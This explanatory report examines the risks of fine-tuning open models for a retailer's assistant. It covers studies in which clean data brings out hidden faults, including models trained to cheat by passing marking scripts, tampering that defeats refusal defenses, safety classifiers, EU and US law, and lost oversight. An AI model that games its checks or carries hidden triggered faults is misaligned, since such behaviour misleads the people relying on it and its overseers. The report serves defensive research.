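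The retailer's archive might contain a few hundred conversations in which one team misled shoppers about warranties. These experiments suggest that a model trained on the archive could pass a general safety test and still misbehave when a question resembled those conversations. The researchers fine-tuned their GPT models through OpenAI's service, so keeping the weights at a closed lab doesn't prevent this.

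Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can bring out a fault that bad data alone would not cause. In their main experiment, the fault was a harmless habit of answering in German. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, only faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. A copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

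In the first batch, the number task and the name Michael always appeared together, so training had no way to tell which one went with German. It linked German to the task, which had no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists showed the same task without any trace of German, which left the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for the strength of the learned habit:

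L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂))

Here n₁ is the number of bad examples, n₂ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 bad lists alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated text leaves it at 3%. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation, since it doesn't account for every result.

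They saw a smaller effect with harmful behavior. They trained a model on 970 examples of cheating on small tasks, each with an instruction that passing the marking script was all that mattered. Given that instruction, the trained model produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with honest work under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the cheating instruction but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

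The researchers used small models and built the bad data on purpose, but the results are still a problem for any company that checks its training data one batch at a time. If the retailer bought invented conversations from a supplier and tested a model trained only on those, it might find nothing wrong. The fault could appear once the retailer added its own archive to the training data.

### What a company can do

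The easiest repair is a short round of training on refusals. Guo and colleagues needed only ten examples to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary ones, and 50 examples after fine-tuning on 5,000. Restoring the refusals took little data because the models still partly had them. The models mostly kept their other abilities, though one lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Starting every answer with an apology also helped, cutting one model's rate of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, but it would make a customer assistant much less useful. The hidden faults that Dubiński and colleagues studied are harder to remove, so a company shouldn't assume that a good score after refusal training rules them out.

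Makers could also try to build models whose refusals survive later training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including five with such defenses, and found that deliberate tampering could defeat the safeguards of every one. One defense did somewhat better against accidental damage. After ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.35 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

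A filter runs separately from the model, so fine-tuning the model can't weaken it. Fireworks AI's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes a classifier that checks both requests and answers and identifies the type of harm. Fireworks offers the classifier on dedicated chips, which would cost the retailer far more than running a small model on the shared service. A small company may therefore need a cheaper way to host the filter.

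Customers who want to write their own rules can use the classifier in Fireworks AI's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. A retailer, for example, could tell it to flag any promised refund above a certain amount. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, this classifier scores 82.9% and 79.3% on two public tests. The scores penalize both missed harm and false alarms. A version with about a sixth as many weights did just as well. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still be more accurate.

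The retailer should test the finished model, trained on the full mixture of data, and include prompts that resemble each source. Staff should also read some of the answers, given how badly Llama Guard judged single letters. If 300 harmful test requests produce no unsafe answers, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 1%. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify each example's source, such as a supplier's template, before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this.

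### Who is responsible in law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider too only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The company's duties then cover only its own changes and new training data. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, but its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

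A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed figure, which according to the law firm Freshfields is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models, or about 3.3 × 10²². The retailer's run of 5 × 10¹⁸ operations is less than a six-thousandth of that. Other parts of the Act can still apply to the finished assistant, such as the duty to make clear to shoppers that they are talking to a machine.

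Cursor is one of the few companies that would probably have become a provider by fine-tuning. If its own figure and Epoch AI's estimate are right, it trained Composer 2 with about three times the computing that Moonshot had used for the base model, or nine times the threshold. The two companies' total of about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations would also exceed 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Providers of such models must test them for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Cursor could argue that a coding model isn't general enough to count.

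American state laws set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning they do. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same thresholds. A large retailer could easily exceed the revenue threshold, but its fine-tuning would fall far below the computing threshold. Even Composer 2 used less than a quarter of 10²⁶ operations.

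| | EU provider duties | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer training a small model | No | No |
| Cursor, for Composer 2 | Probably | No |
| Fireworks, hosting Kimi | Probably not | No |
| Fireworks, for Ember-1 | Probably not | Probably not |

These rules mostly don't apply to Fireworks as a host, because they focus on whoever develops a model. It's less clear whether they apply to Fireworks for Ember-1, which it trained and sells under its own name. Fireworks hasn't disclosed how much computing it used, but a third of what Moonshot used for Kimi K3 would be a lot for a project aimed at shortening the model's reasoning. Fireworks probably took in more than $500 million in 2026, so the strictest American duties could also apply to it if it ever trained a model with 10²⁶ operations.

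That leaves contracts and ordinary law, such as consumer protection. According to ConductAtlas, Fireworks's terms make business customers fully responsible for what their users do on the service. If the retailer's assistant gives a shopper dangerous advice, the retailer is likely to be held responsible first, and it may have little chance of recovering the cost from Fireworks or Moonshot.

### Why a narrow model can be less dangerous

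The retailer's sorting model can do little harm even if it no longer refuses any request. The retailer's software accepts only one of forty categories from it, so the worst result is a request in the wrong queue. The part of the assistant that writes answers is riskier because it could make false promises or respond badly to a shopper who mentions suicide. It still can't issue a refund or open a file unless the retailer connects it to software that can.

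Training a model for one job doesn't by itself limit it to that job. A general model fine-tuned on parcel questions can usually still write an essay or a computer program. The models that gave single-letter answers in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study had overlearned their task, a fault that isn't a dependable safeguard. The surrounding software has to set the limits by restricting the tools the model can use and the answers it can send.

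Composer 2 is a specialized model too, but it runs commands on developers' computers for long stretches. A fault in it could damage files or leak private code. A company deciding how much safety testing to do should therefore look first at what its model can do without a person's approval.

### Who gains power, and who loses oversight

Wide ownership would make businesses less dependent on the decisions of a few labs. Such decisions have already affected OpenAI's fine-tuning customers and Spellbook, whose supplier, Anthropic, became a competitor. If nearly every business rented from the same few companies, those companies could decide which uses of AI to allow and on what terms, and a faulty update from one of them could affect all its customers at once. A business that has its own weights can refuse an update, and can move its model to another host if its supplier becomes a rival.

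Ownership spreads this power less widely than Fireworks's slogan suggests. Thousands of companies may train their own models, but they start from models made by about a dozen developers, and most rent the chips to run them. A hidden fault in Kimi could carry over to many of the models that companies build on it.

The drawback is that no one oversees all the models. A lab can notice the same suspicious request coming from fifty accounts, block it everywhere and retire a model that turns out to be dangerous. If fifty companies run their own models, each sees only one odd request, and no one can withdraw all fifty models. Governments would also find it harder to learn of accidents, because incident-reporting rules apply mainly to developers of the largest models.

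Fireworks's ordinary customers add little to the danger of deliberate misuse. A criminal can already download an open model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that removing the model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Publishing the weights creates that danger, whether or not a retailer later trains a copy to answer questions about parcels. Fireworks contributes indirectly by enlarging the market for open models, which gives their makers more reason to publish them.

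Hosts could restore some of the lost oversight. Few criminals can afford the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so most people who want to use the largest open models need a company like Fireworks. Fireworks could check who its customers are, run a classifier over their traffic and keep only the alerts, which would reveal some misuse without storing every conversation. Customers would have to accept weaker privacy promises, and some would move to a host that didn't check. Hosts also can't monitor models that people run themselves on a single chip, and models that small are improving quickly, as Couch found in his coding test.
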